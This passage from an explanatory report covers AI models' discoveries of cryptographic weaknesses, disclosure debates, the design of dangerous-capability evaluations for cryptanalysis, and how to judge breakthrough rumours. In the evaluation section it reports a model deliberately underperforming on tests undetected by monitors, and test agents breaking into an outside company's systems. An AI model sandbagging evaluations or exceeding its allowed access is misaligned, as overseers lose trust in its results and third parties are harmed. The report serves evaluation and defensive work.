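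Officials' actions also support the assurance about post-quantum standards. The NSA left its recommendation of ML-KEM and ML-DSA unchanged and urged everyone to adopt them faster. Valsorda is also reassured by the lattice papers, because they suggest that the AI companies have searched these standards for weaknesses and found nothing worse. That argument is weakened by the companies' confirmation this week that they don't always publish their most serious findings.

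### Limits on further research

Some of the restrictions came before the public warnings. The Information reported on November 30 that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes the passage in which Chen extends his warning to models that only employees can use and says that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". VandeHei reports that the Trump administration also asked the companies to pause such work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. He couldn't establish whether all the companies complied.

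In their joint statement, however, Anthropic and OpenAI defend this kind of research. They write that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release to learn what the models can do and to give defenders time to act. They are also adding safeguards to commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A company could reconcile the two policies by letting a small authorised team continue and blocking everyone else, but neither company describes such an arrangement in the statement.

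A complete halt would slow only the companies that took part, and it would leave them unable to say what their own models can do. Schneier expects OpenAI's restriction to help for a few months, until openly available models catch up. The November attacks on obscure schemes by the Chinese company MiniMax show that strong work is going on outside the US, but they don't show how soon anyone else will find what Anthropic and OpenAI found.

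### Whether to publish

The main argument for secrecy is that replacing an algorithm takes years. If the companies published a method now, attackers could use and improve it while most systems still depended on the old algorithm.

Keeping an attack secret protects digital signatures more than encrypted messages. A forged signature is useful only while software still accepts the old scheme, so an attack that stays secret until everyone has switched does no harm. But an eavesdropper who has already recorded messages can wait until the attack becomes public and then decrypt them. Whitehouse says post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, which limits what eavesdroppers can still collect, but upgrading the systems that check identities will take longer.

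It is now public knowledge that there is something to find, and knowing that helps, as Ducas said of the HAWK attack. Withholding the names of the algorithms keeps some of that help from rivals. But Valsorda took less than a day to publish a guess based on the NSA's advice, and a foreign intelligence service can read the same document.

The secrecy also makes things harder for system owners, who have to decide what to replace first without knowing what is weak. Prince told them to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk, while the NSA offered larger RSA keys as a stopgap. The two pieces of advice may be compatible, but an administrator with limited time can't tell. Johnson describes the speculation that resulted, including fears that banks would become vulnerable within days or weeks. More precise information might have prevented some of this, though naming a widely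 used algorithm could also have caused panic.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped lay the theoretical foundations of cryptography, accepts temporary silence about weaknesses but opposes halting research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use and people need time to assess and fix the problem. She opposes slowing discovery itself because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay within one country or a handful of companies. She also argues that much of cryptography's strength comes from open inquiry and independent review. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in confidence in the field because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

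Anthropic and OpenAI cite her article in support of continuing their research, but they have done less to meet her standard of independent review, since they are withholding their methods and have given no date for releasing them. The companies could let a panel of independent cryptographers examine the withheld findings, as Anthropic did with its lattice papers, and have the panel publish only an estimate of what an attack would cost. More people would then know the findings, but system owners would have an estimate from outside the companies and governments involved.

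## How to design a dangerous-capability evaluation for cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI found their unpublished weaknesses while testing unreleased models, but the joint statement that Anthropic posted doesn't describe the tests. Such a test is a dangerous-capability evaluation if a bad result would change how the developer releases or guards the model. A good design therefore starts with those decisions.

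### Decisions that depend on the result

OpenAI faced these decisions in the summer of 2026 with Astra, a model that was unusually good at attacking software. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy. Further tests convinced the company that it had, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its safeguards and planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers at first. It released the model on September 3.

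A cryptography evaluation has to inform several decisions, and each needs different evidence. Before a public release, the developer needs to know what a criminal with a few thousand dollars could do with the model. To decide which employees may use an internal version, the developer needs to know what that version can do with millions of dollars. Governments need to hear about specific findings, such as a flaw in a signature scheme that banks use, and the model's average score hardly matters to them.

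### Cryptography in the companies' safety policies

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 sets thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It sets none for cryptography or cyberattacks, although Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about its attack on the scheme the month before.

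The threshold for automated research comes closest to covering cryptanalysis. It applies to fields in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. Cryptanalysis fits that description well. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it considers progress there easier to assess than in other fields. Progress in cryptanalysis may be even easier to assess, since a program can automatically check whether a practical attack works. The listed thresholds are a minimum, so Anthropic could cover cryptography in its regular risk reports without changing the policy.

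A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown software flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on such systems given only a general goal. A model that could forge signatures on software updates might meet the second condition. Finding a mathematical result that cut the work of breaking a standard from 2^128 to 2^90 operations would meet neither, even though governments would want to know about it immediately.

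The cyber evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include no test of cryptanalysis. They measure how well the model finds and exploits software flaws, analyses compiled programs and carries out long attacks on networks. OpenAI's three catastrophic scenarios are a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. A broken signature scheme could contribute to any of them.

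### A ladder of targets

A test that used only deployed standards would probably produce a score of zero until a model broke one, which would be too late for a warning. Old, broken schemes leave almost no room to measure a better model, because Claude Mythos 5 has already broken 47 of the 49 in CryptanalysisBench. OpenAI retired two of its software tests for this reason, and Astra scored 100% on a third, ExploitBench, even at the lowest effort setting.

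Testers therefore need targets at several levels of difficulty. The table extends the tiers that Fluri and colleagues used and lists a suggested response to success at each tier.

| Target | Example | What success would suggest | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemes with published practical attacks | FEAL-4, SIKE | The model can carry out known attacks | Record the score |
| Schemes broken after the model's training | AIMer | It can work out an attack it has never seen | Run longer tests |
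| Weakened versions of unbroken schemes | Reduced-round AES | It can do some of a specialist's work | Review the safeguards |
| Full-strength schemes not in use | SpoC, HAWK | It can find flaws that designers missed | Tell the designers and restrict access |
| Deployed standards | AES-128, ML-KEM | Real systems may be at risk | Restrict the result, check it and notify governments |

Fluri and colleagues plan to replace their weakened versions with stronger ones as models solve them. That keeps the test useful, but testers should also keep running some of the old versions so they can compare models from different years.

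The lower targets need safeguards against models succeeding from memory, as OpenAI's results on ExploitBench show. Astra failed to exploit the 2023 software flaw described in the test, but it then recalled another flaw from 2024 and used that to take control of the program. OpenAI suspected that such knowledge had inflated the perfect score, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public after the model's training data ended.

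New cryptographic attacks are much rarer than new software flaws, and each is useful for testing models only until developers train the next ones. The AIMer attack appeared in May 2026, so it will probably be in future models' training data. Cryptographers could help by sharing attacks with evaluators before publishing them. For example, other companies could have tested their models on HAWK in the weeks between Anthropic's warning to HAWK's designers and the public announcement, with little risk that the answer was in the models' training data. The evaluators would have had to hide HAWK among schemes with no known flaw, because knowing that an attack exists makes it easier to find.

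Memorization is less of a problem for targets that nobody has broken. A model can't recall an attack on a deployed standard if its training data doesn't contain one, though it may still take most of the ideas from published work.

### Separate scores for different kinds of success

A single total of wins would hide the difference between a flaw in a scheme and a typing error in its sample code. Fluri and colleagues sorted second-tier wins into design flaws, gaps in specifications, bugs in code and accidents of scaling down, which call for different responses. A design flaw in a widely used scheme may take years to fix and justifies telling a government. A bug calls for a private message to the maintainers. If the testers accidentally weakened a scheme by scaling it down, they only have to correct the test.

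The mix of wins also changes as models improve. Among first-tier wins, the share that exploited the scheme's design rose from just over half for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about four-fifths for Mythos 5. A total would understate that progress, because it counts a design flaw and a coding error equally.

Sorting the wins takes expert time, but testers could automate part of it. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, another software test, couldn't reliably identify which flaw a model had used. OpenAI then added an agent that repairs the suspected file and checks whether the attack still works. For a cipher, testers could run the winning program against a second implementation, written independently from the specification. If the attack still works, the problem is probably in the design or specification, and if it fails, the model probably exploited a bug. Testers would need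 a second implementation only for the schemes a model has beaten, which is far less work than correcting the code of every scheme.

### A conventional attack on the same budget

A model's success means little if a standard program would have done as well on the same computer. Neural networks trained on lattice problems looked much less impressive once Karenin and colleagues ran conventional attacks on the same tasks. OpenAI uses such comparisons in biology. In one test, since retired, it had Astra design DNA sequences to bind to particular proteins and compared them with designs from Ledidi, a free program. Astra's designs won about 11% of the time, far below the 90% that OpenAI had taken as a sign of a worrying advance.

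For a weakened cipher, the simplest comparison is a search through every key. If the key has 40 bits, eight processor cores can try every key in less than nine minutes at Gohr's rate of 2^28 keys per second per core. A model that breaks this version within two hours may therefore have only run such a search.

Elliptic curves allow a finer measurement, because the best general attack on a curve with b-bit keys takes about 2^(b/2) operations and testers can choose b. If testers can run 2^50 operations, the general attack can break curves of about 100 bits. If a model broke 120-bit curves with no known special weakness in the same number of operations, it would have reduced the work from 2^60 operations to 2^50, roughly a thousandfold. Testers would detect this improvement while the 256-bit curves in use were probably still far too large to break.

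Testers also need to know how well specialists would do. OpenAI had 12 biologists with PhDs take one of its laboratory tests and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its threshold. A similar study in cryptography would be expensive because few people are experts in any one kind of scheme. But a handful of experts working for two days on the middle levels of the ladder would give a useful reference point.

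### Effort, money and human help

A model may give up early, as Anthropic's did on AES, unless someone prompts it to continue. Testers should therefore spend part of the budget improving the prompts and tools until further changes no longer help.

Evaluators also have to decide how much human help to allow. When OpenAI tested Astra on a browser and an operating system, its experts could supervise the work for safety and check the results, but they couldn't suggest ideas. Astra could use up to 64 assistant copies of itself. It built a working attack on the browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that their test version lacked some of the official version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack.

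Banning hints isolates what the model can do alone, but a real attacker may be a trained cryptographer who can spot a dead end. Fluri and colleagues found that Mythos 5 sometimes had a valid collision or a recovered key after 16 hours and still failed to produce a working attack program. They think a little human help at that point could raise the scores considerably. An evaluation should therefore include some runs in which a specialist works with the model, and report them separately.

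Testing every scheme with a large budget would cost too much. Spending the $100,000 that Anthropic spent on HAWK on each of the 191 schemes in CryptanalysisBench would cost about $19 million per model. A developer could instead give every scheme a few hours and spend $100,000 on each of the ten whose failure would do the most harm, for about $1 million. The results should show how success rises with spending, as OpenAI's do for ExploitGym. If success is still rising when the budget is spent, the test hasn't reached the limit of the model's ability.

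A model may also underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without the monitors detecting it. As a precaution, evaluators can include schemes that the model or a weaker predecessor has already broken. An unexpected failure on those would suggest that the model isn't trying, although this wouldn't catch a model that underperformed only on the most dangerous targets.

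### Safeguards off, then on

Safeguards prevented Fluri and colleagues from testing two models, and they can also make a model seem much less capable than it is. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme that relaxes the safeguards for approved defenders.

Developers often run dangerous-capability evaluations on a "helpful-only" version of a model, which they have trained not to refuse. That training can also damage other skills, so a cryptography evaluation should test the ordinary version too and report the higher score. OpenAI did this on a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, where the helpful-only model scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40.

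The developer then needs a second set of runs with the safeguards on, including attempts to get around them. The first set measures what a thief or an employee with full access could do with the model, and the second measures what an ordinary customer could do. If the two scores are close, the safeguards have little effect.

### How guessing produces false successes

In security games that only ask which of two messages a ciphertext contains, Fluri and colleagues require at least 17 wins in 20, because a program that guesses wins half of them. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of wins and losses for a guesser. Of these, 1,140 have exactly 17 wins, 190 have 18, 20 have 19 and one has 20. The chance of passing by luck is therefore

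(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

That is a reasonable risk for one program. But a benchmark checks many. If 100 independent programs do nothing but guess, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.00129)^100 ≈ 0.12, or about 12%.

With 1,000 programs, it rises to about 72%. If a model is reported to have broken one scheme out of several hundred in this type of game, the result could be due to luck.

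The easiest remedy is to make every program that passes play another 20 games against fresh secrets. A guesser passes both rounds about 1.7 times in a million, so the risk that at least one of 100 guessers passes falls from 12% to about one in 6,000. Testers should also count every submission, including those from discarded earlier runs, because each is another chance to pass by luck.

A strict threshold also rejects real attacks. A program that identifies the right message 80% of the time has broken the scheme by cryptographers' standards, but would usually fail the test. The table compares 20 games with 200, where a threshold of 122 wins protects about equally well against guessing.

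| True rate of winning | Chance of 17 or more wins in 20 | Chance of 122 or more wins in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.13% | about 0.1% |
| 65% | 4% | about 90% |
| 80% | 41% | over 99.9% |

More games take more computing time, which Fluri and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of their method. Testers could save the long test for programs that win, say, 13 to 16 of the first 20 games, if they set that rule in advance and account for the extra chance of passing in their calculation.

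### Results that nobody can run

CryptanalysisBench counts only attacks that run, so a theoretical attack on a deployed standard would score nothing. For future versions, Fluri and colleagues suggest writing security games in the language of a proof checker, so that a model could win by proving that its attack works. This would help check the attack's logic, but someone would still have to confirm that the proved statement is the right one and that the operation count is realistic.

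Until such a system exists, testers could require three things from a model that reports a theoretical attack: a formula for the time, data and memory needed at every size, a program that runs the attack on small versions, and a prediction of how long each of those runs will take. If the measured times grow faster than the formula predicts, the attack probably won't work as described at full size. The test takes little compute, and trials on small versions exposed the mistaken earlier attack on HAWK.

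Claims that pass still need expert review. Two researchers spent nearly a month checking the AES attack, so ten similar claims would take them most of a year. The developer should rank claims by how much damage each would do if correct, and have reviewers ready before the tests begin.

The developer also has to decide what to do while the reviewers work. OpenAI strengthened its controls on Astra when it could no longer rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached that level. The same rule would make sense for a claimed attack on a deployed standard, but only after the claim has passed the tests that take little effort. Language models produce many convincing mistakes, and a developer that stopped work for each of them would soon ignore the rule.

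### Reporting failures with the effort behind them

"The model found no attack" could describe a two-hour run or a year's work by hundreds of copies. This is why CIRG asked AI companies to report their effort along with their failures.

A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model cannot break a scheme. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Fluri and colleagues made two attempts, and a model with a 78% success rate would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. Two failures are therefore good evidence only against success rates above 78%. Thirty failures would rule out rates above about 10%, but at $100,000 an attempt they would cost $3 million for one scheme.

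Even 30 failures are evidence only about that model with the same tools and prompts. If Anthropic had repeated its first AES prompt 30 times, the model would probably have replied 30 times that the problem was too hard. A useful report of a failure therefore includes the exact version of the target, the model, the number of runs, the computing used, the instructions, any human help and the reason each run ended. A model may fail because it refused, gave up or ran out of time, and only a longer run or a better prompt will show whether it could have succeeded.

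Near misses should be counted separately from other failures. Many of the tasks that Mythos 5 failed both with two hours and with 16 hours needed more computation than is practical. In others, the model had found a genuine break but failed at the last step. For a company deciding whether to release a model, a near miss is closer to a success than to a failure. But the company shouldn't publish the details of a near miss on a deployed scheme, because an attacker could continue from them.

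These reports would help cipher designers and standards bodies as much as evaluators, because a serious, well-documented attempt by a strong model that fails to break a cipher is a new reason to trust that cipher.

### What to settle before testing starts

When Anthropic published the HAWK attack in July, it asked how researchers should respond if a model found a weakness that immediately affected real systems, and called on governments, academics and industry to help answer. Within about four months, Anthropic and OpenAI had to tell the public that they had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The companies say they consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when, so they worked out at least part of their response plan after the discovery.

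A developer can settle most of it earlier, because the right people to tell depend on the type of finding:

| Finding | Whom to tell first | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in a cryptographic library | The maintainers | After they release a patch |
| Flaw in a scheme that nobody uses yet | The designers | Within weeks, as with HAWK |
| Attack on a standard that costs far too much to run | Independent cryptographers and the standards body | After they have checked it, as with the lattice papers |
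| Attack on a standard that a government could run | Governments and the standards body | The cost estimate early, the method after most users have switched |

The last case is the hardest because a government's experts on codes often work for an agency that also breaks them. A private warning gives that agency a chance to use the attack. Telling several governments reduces the advantage of any one, but increases the risk of a leak. The developer could limit both problems by agreeing in advance to publish at least the names of the affected algorithms by a deadline that an outside body could extend.

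Reviewers need the same preparation. They should already have signed confidentiality agreements, and the group should cover the main kinds of scheme and include people with no stake in the developer. CIRG's members received Anthropic's lattice results two weeks before publication, which was enough time for an initial assessment of an attack that nobody could run. A practical attack on a deployed scheme would need a faster check by fewer people.

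Security has to cover the transcripts and the model as well as the final write-up, because the transcript of a successful run contains the attack and anyone who can use the same model may be able to find it again. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models. OpenAI encrypts Astra's files, isolates the systems where it trains and tests such models, and has monitors that can call in a person to stop a run.

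The test itself can also cause damage. OpenAI reports that agents being tested on ExploitGym broke into an outside company's systems in what it calls the Hugging Face incident. Testers have little reason to accept that risk, because most cryptanalysis can run offline if they supply the research papers and software in advance.

Finally, the testers should decide when to stop. To measure ability, it may be enough for a model to show that its attack works on a small version of the cipher and to estimate the resources needed at full size. Letting the model continue until the attack is fast and easy to use would make the resulting file much more dangerous while only slightly improving the evidence.

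### Objections to public and private tests

A public benchmark could help attackers. Its automatic checker is the main concern, because a program that can confirm whether an attack worked is also a convenient way to train a model to attack ciphers. The list of targets is less of a concern, since most of the schemes in CryptanalysisBench are long abandoned and their code is already public. But designers can also use the checker to test a new scheme before anyone depends on it, and Fluri and colleagues released it partly for that purpose. Public tests also let outsiders compare models from companies that would not share their private results. For example, MiniMax's November results were easy to interpret because the company had used the same setup as Fluri and colleagues.

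Private tests avoid this problem, but the public must then trust a company's account of its own product. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring outside review of some risk reports. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must see everything the law allows. They publish their own assessment, including whether the company had good reasons for what it removed from the public version. The policy requires such a review at least when a model has reached the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out a great deal. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a public or private review in other cases. A cryptography test could use the same procedure at any level.

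Suppose a company says privately that it can forge signatures in some scheme. An independent cryptographer could generate a new key pair, give the company only the public key, and ask it to sign a sentence of her choice. A valid signature would be strong evidence that the attack works, and the company wouldn't have to reveal how. If nobody can run the attack, the company could publish a hash of its write-up. When it later releases the write-up, anyone can confirm that the document hasn't changed since the hash was published, although the hash doesn't show that the attack is correct.

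These arrangements don't answer a more basic objection, that searching for weaknesses in deployed standards may create the attack that people fear. Biologists face a similar choice, and OpenAI's test of how well a model can predict whether coronaviruses will enter cells used data from pseudoviruses that couldn't reproduce, as a stand-in for more dangerous work. Cryptographers can use weakened ciphers and abandoned schemes as stand-ins, and a developer can learn a lot from these without attacking anything in use. But progress on a weakened cipher doesn't reliably predict progress on the full one, and a model that can break six rounds of AES may get no further. To find out whether a deployed standard is safe from a new model, somebody has to let the model attack it, preferably before the model is available to anyone who wouldn't report what it found.

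## How to tell a real shift from hype

An evaluation report can describe what an attack targets, what resources it needs and how it was checked, but most people first hear of a new attack from a headline or a social media post. In late November 2026, social media posts claimed that an AI company could break RSA-2048 (RSA with 2,048-bit keys). Nobody has produced evidence for this claim, but two other discoveries that contributed to the same rumours were real.

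### November 25 to December 5

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog on November 25 that he was "virtually certain" Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" in cryptanalysis, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). He had noticed, among other things, that none of the 376 research results OpenAI released in October were about cryptography. BigGo Finance also attributes to him the more specific claim that one or both companies may have found a way to factor large numbers in polynomial time on ordinary computers. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported the same day that he had qualified this claim and that neither company had publicly confirmed such an algorithm.

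Also on November 25, Google Research uploaded six papers by Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on Gemini 4. Two were about factoring, and some readers took them as proof that AI had cracked RSA. The first proves a running time with the same form as the number field sieve's, without the unproven assumptions that mathematicians had needed until then. But the constant in the formula is at least 105, compared with about 1.92 for the practical sieve, according to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, a Chinese news report. For a 2,048-bit number, the textbook formula with a constant of 105 gives

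exp(105 × 42.1) ≈ 2^6,380 steps.

Trial division, which tries every possible divisor up to the square root, would take 2^1,024 steps for a 2,048-bit number. The proved bound is lower than trial division's step count only for numbers longer than about 45,000 bits.

The second paper removes random choices from the algorithm and still guarantees a subexponential running time. 杨 describes this as a first, but *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (Rousseau, 2026) proved a subexponential bound a month earlier, less than 24 hours after the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Google's bound may still be lower. Neither result speeds up factoring in practice, because the ordinary sieve already runs faster than these theorems guarantee.

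Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, said the Google papers "didn't break anything" and were very likely where the rumour came from. He was right that they broke nothing, but they more likely gave apparent support to an existing rumour than started it. BigGo Finance quotes another observer as saying that talk of breakthroughs at Anthropic and OpenAI had been going around for about ten days.

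In *Every call* (2026), posted on November 27, Aaronson tried to separate two kinds of claim. He had specific information about a coming theoretical breakthrough that would not endanger any system in use. He had also heard endless rumours of more dangerous attacks, but knew nothing specific about them. Others had blurred the distinction by the end of the weekend. Elon Musk replied to a claim about RSA-2048 that he had "heard this from a few people", and on Monday, November 30, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) said its cryptographers were reviewing the matter intensively. The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) notes that the agency declined to give an assessment before it had finished. Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026) nevertheless appeared under a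 headline saying that the agency "warns RSA may have been cracked".

The theoretical breakthrough came out the same day. It was Anthropic's theorem about structured lattices, which has nothing to do with factoring. Its title had already leaked in an odd way, as Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recounts. Charles Hoskinson, who knew of the result, had posted a hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. Another user then had AI models generate plausible titles until one matched the hash. (Anyone who commits to a secret this way should add a long random string to it first.)

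For two days, the lattice paper seemed to explain all the rumours. Then the US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and on December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that these were separate from the lattice results. Anyone who dismissed all the rumours on November 29, or believed the most popular version, would have been wrong.

The BSI apparently hasn't published a verdict on RSA-2048. It joined the calls to move to post-quantum cryptography on December 3, and two days later Grams IT's *RSA hält, P-256 wackelt* (2026), a German blog post that reconstructs the week, still found no evidence of a break. The companies haven't named the affected algorithms, so nobody outside can rule out that RSA is one of them. But the NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA for systems that can't switch yet, which makes a fast factoring method unlikely. A key of that length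 takes about four million times as much work to factor with the sieve as a 2,048-bit key. If there were an algorithm whose running time grew only as the cube of the key length, the longer key would take just 3.4 times as much work and add very little protection.

### Seven questions for a new claim

1. Is the target at full strength, and does anyone use it? A claim can pass one half of this test and fail the other. AES is everywhere, but not with seven rounds.

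2. Does the attack run? If it does, outsiders can check it cheaply. Someone who could factor 2,048-bit numbers could prove it by publishing the two primes of a well-known challenge number. A company that wants to keep its method secret might decline, so the lack of a demonstration doesn't disprove the claim.

3. Does it beat the best conventional method at equal cost? The cost should include training, preprocessing and failed runs, and the conventional method should get the same hardware.

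4. Is the flaw in the design, the code or the device? Maintainers can patch a library in days, but it can take years to replace a standard.

5. Has someone outside checked it? A computer-checked proof settles the theorem, but not the cost of an attack at real key sizes. For practical attacks, the cryptographer Yu Yu, whom Tangermann quotes, recommends that companies announce the discovery, keep the details secret and allow time for people to switch. That may be the safest policy, but it leaves outsiders unable to answer most of these questions.

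6. Does it carry over to other schemes? An attack on a rarely used scheme matters much more if it exploits a problem that popular schemes share.

7. Do defenders change what they do? Grams IT reports that from March 15, 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, a common elliptic curve. This forces other organisations to replace keys within about three months, so it is stronger evidence of concern than a statement, though defenders can also act out of caution. Share prices are poor evidence, because most traders know no more than anyone else. Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, reports that Cloudflare's shares rose more than 10% during the scare.

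The table applies the questions to the main findings.

| Finding | Full strength and in use? | Runs? | Beats conventional methods? | Where is the flaw? | Checked outside? | Carries over? | Have defenders acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks on Speck, 13 of 22 rounds | No | Yes | Yes | Weakened design | Partly | To other weakened ciphers | No |
| Networks on LWE | No | Yes | No | Very sparse secrets | Partly | Not to ML-KEM | No |
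| Networks on side channels | Full AES, on test devices | Yes | When traces are misaligned | Device | Yes | To similar chips | Not reported |
| Six abandoned schemes from CryptanalysisBench | Full strength, not in use | Yes | Probably | Design | By an automatic test | No | No need |
| HAWK | Not in use | At the smallest size | Yes | Design | Yes | No | Designers withdrew it |
| AES, 7 of 10 rounds | No | No | Yes | Weakened design | Partly | Not known | No |
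| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | No | Yes | Yes | Weakened design | No | Not known | No |
| RSA-896 | Shorter than keys in use | Yes | Same method | Short key | Yes | Not to 2,048 bits | No |
| Forgery with 1024-bit RSA | Old keys only | Yes | Yes | Design, if padding is weak | Partly | Not yet to 2,048 bits | Keys already discouraged |
| Google's factoring proofs | No | No | No | None | Not reported | No | No |
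| Lattice theorem | Not at sizes in use | No | Only at enormous sizes | Design | Yes | To some structured lattices | Advice to vary schemes |
| OpenSSL and wolfSSL flaws | Yes | Some do | Not measured | Code | Yes | Seldom | Patches |
| Unpublished weaknesses | In use | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Mathematics | By governments | Not to NIST's post-quantum standards | Yes |

The first two questions matter most to someone who runs a website, and the software flaws are the only published findings that do well on both. The third and sixth may matter more to a cryptographer. The lattice theorem doesn't put anyone's keys at risk today, but it applies to a whole family of schemes.

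The unpublished weaknesses are the hardest case. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from the last column, which is normally the weakest evidence because it is indirect. It deserves more weight than usual here because some of the people changing their plans have seen the results, though even they aren't all consistent. Cloudflare's chief executive first told people not to ignore the warning and then, according to Shostack (2026) in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, retreated to telling them to follow the NSA's guidelines.

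### Symmetric ciphers and public-key schemes

Matthew Green thinks AI is much more likely to endanger public-key schemes than symmetric ciphers. Designers can make a symmetric cipher as messy as they like, but a public-key scheme needs a mathematical problem with a trapdoor, and people have found only a handful of suitable ones. He thinks too few researchers have studied even the older problems, such as RSA, for anyone to be sure that no better attacks exist, and he is even less certain about newer areas such as lattices and error-correcting codes.

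Symmetric and public-key schemes also differ in what defenders can do after an attack. If someone found a practical attack on ten rounds of AES, designers could probably add rounds and accept a slower cipher. A polynomial-time factoring algorithm might leave no RSA key that is both safe and short enough to use. In the worst case, all public-key encryption would be breakable while symmetric ciphers stayed secure. The theorist Russell Impagliazzo described such a world, which he called Minicrypt, as one of five possibilities in 1995. People there could still encrypt messages and sign documents, but two strangers could no longer agree on a secret key over an open line.

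Green doesn't expect this, and he considers the timing fortunate because organisations are replacing their public-key schemes anyway. The replacements are less tested, though. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) says the NSA's call to hurry surprised him because all the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new.

Aaronson expects more damage than Green does. In his November 27 post, he writes that it would be "*astonishing* good luck" if all current protocols survived AI mathematicians unscathed. His claim is about the whole set, so he could still be confident in any particular scheme. If ten independent schemes each had a 90% chance of surviving, there would be only about a 35% chance that all ten survived. Real schemes often rely on the same mathematical problem, so they are more likely to survive or fall together.

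His reaction to the lattice theorem went further than the evidence. Before he could read the paper, he wrote that some of the main post-quantum schemes "are not really 'post-quantum' at all". That reasonably describes some structured problems at unlimited sizes, but the attack is hopeless against ML-KEM at the sizes in use. His older complaint holds up better. When NIST chose structured lattices in 2022, he asked why it didn't accept larger keys in exchange for a problem with less structure to exploit, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

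The programmer George Hotz argues in *Polynomial Time Factoring Algorithm* (geohot, 2026) that factoring has structure that current algorithms exploit poorly, and that an AI will find a fast method within a few more models. He notes that mathematicians proved only in 2002 that a computer can test in polynomial time whether a number is prime. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because fast randomised tests for primes had existed since the 1970s and the 2002 proof mainly removed the randomness. There was no known comparable method for factoring that lacked only a proof. But Hotz is right that nobody has a strong reason to think factoring must be hard.

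Other specialists expect less. Guillemet doubted that anyone had completely broken RSA, and Aumasson expects language models to find mistakes in proofs but not to break well-studied symmetric ciphers. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, called the November rumours irresponsible and noted that RSA is still in use 32 years after Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could break it. This is a good reply to anyone alarmed by the lattice theorem, which also needs a quantum computer, but it doesn't address attacks that run on ordinary computers. The US agencies made their announcement the day after *Cryptopocalypse* appeared.

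The published breaks give Green's view only modest support. Language models found design flaws in six full-strength schemes from CryptanalysisBench's second tier, three of them post-quantum (KINDI, LOCKER and ROLLO-I) and three symmetric (SpoC, Waterfall and Blender). The benchmark took 63 post-quantum and 120 symmetric schemes from NIST's competitions, so post-quantum schemes were broken at about twice the rate, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. The three symmetric failures show that a messy design isn't enough to make a scheme secure. All three had received far less attention than AES, and scrutiny may explain AES's record just as well as messiness does.

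### Early signs

For symmetric ciphers, the clearest sign of a real shift would be a practical attack on more rounds. The best attack on six rounds of AES takes about 2^40 operations, or a little over an hour on one processor core at Gohr's rate of 2^28 a second. The balanced version of this year's attack on seven rounds still needs about 2^96 each of time, data and memory. If all three fell below about 2^60, AES would lose a round of its practical security margin, and cryptographers would have reason to worry about eight rounds. Another improvement from 2^96 to 2^90 would mean much less. The work needed to attack seven rounds of ChaCha has fallen by a factor of more than 2^47 since 2024, but a second fall of the same size would leave it near 2^94, still far from practical.

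The LEA attack may provide an earlier test. If Anthropic publishes it and others reproduce it, it will be a confirmed case of a language model turning a theoretical attack on a standard cipher into a practical one. Extending the attack from 13 rounds to 16 or 17 would be more worrying than making it faster on the same 13.

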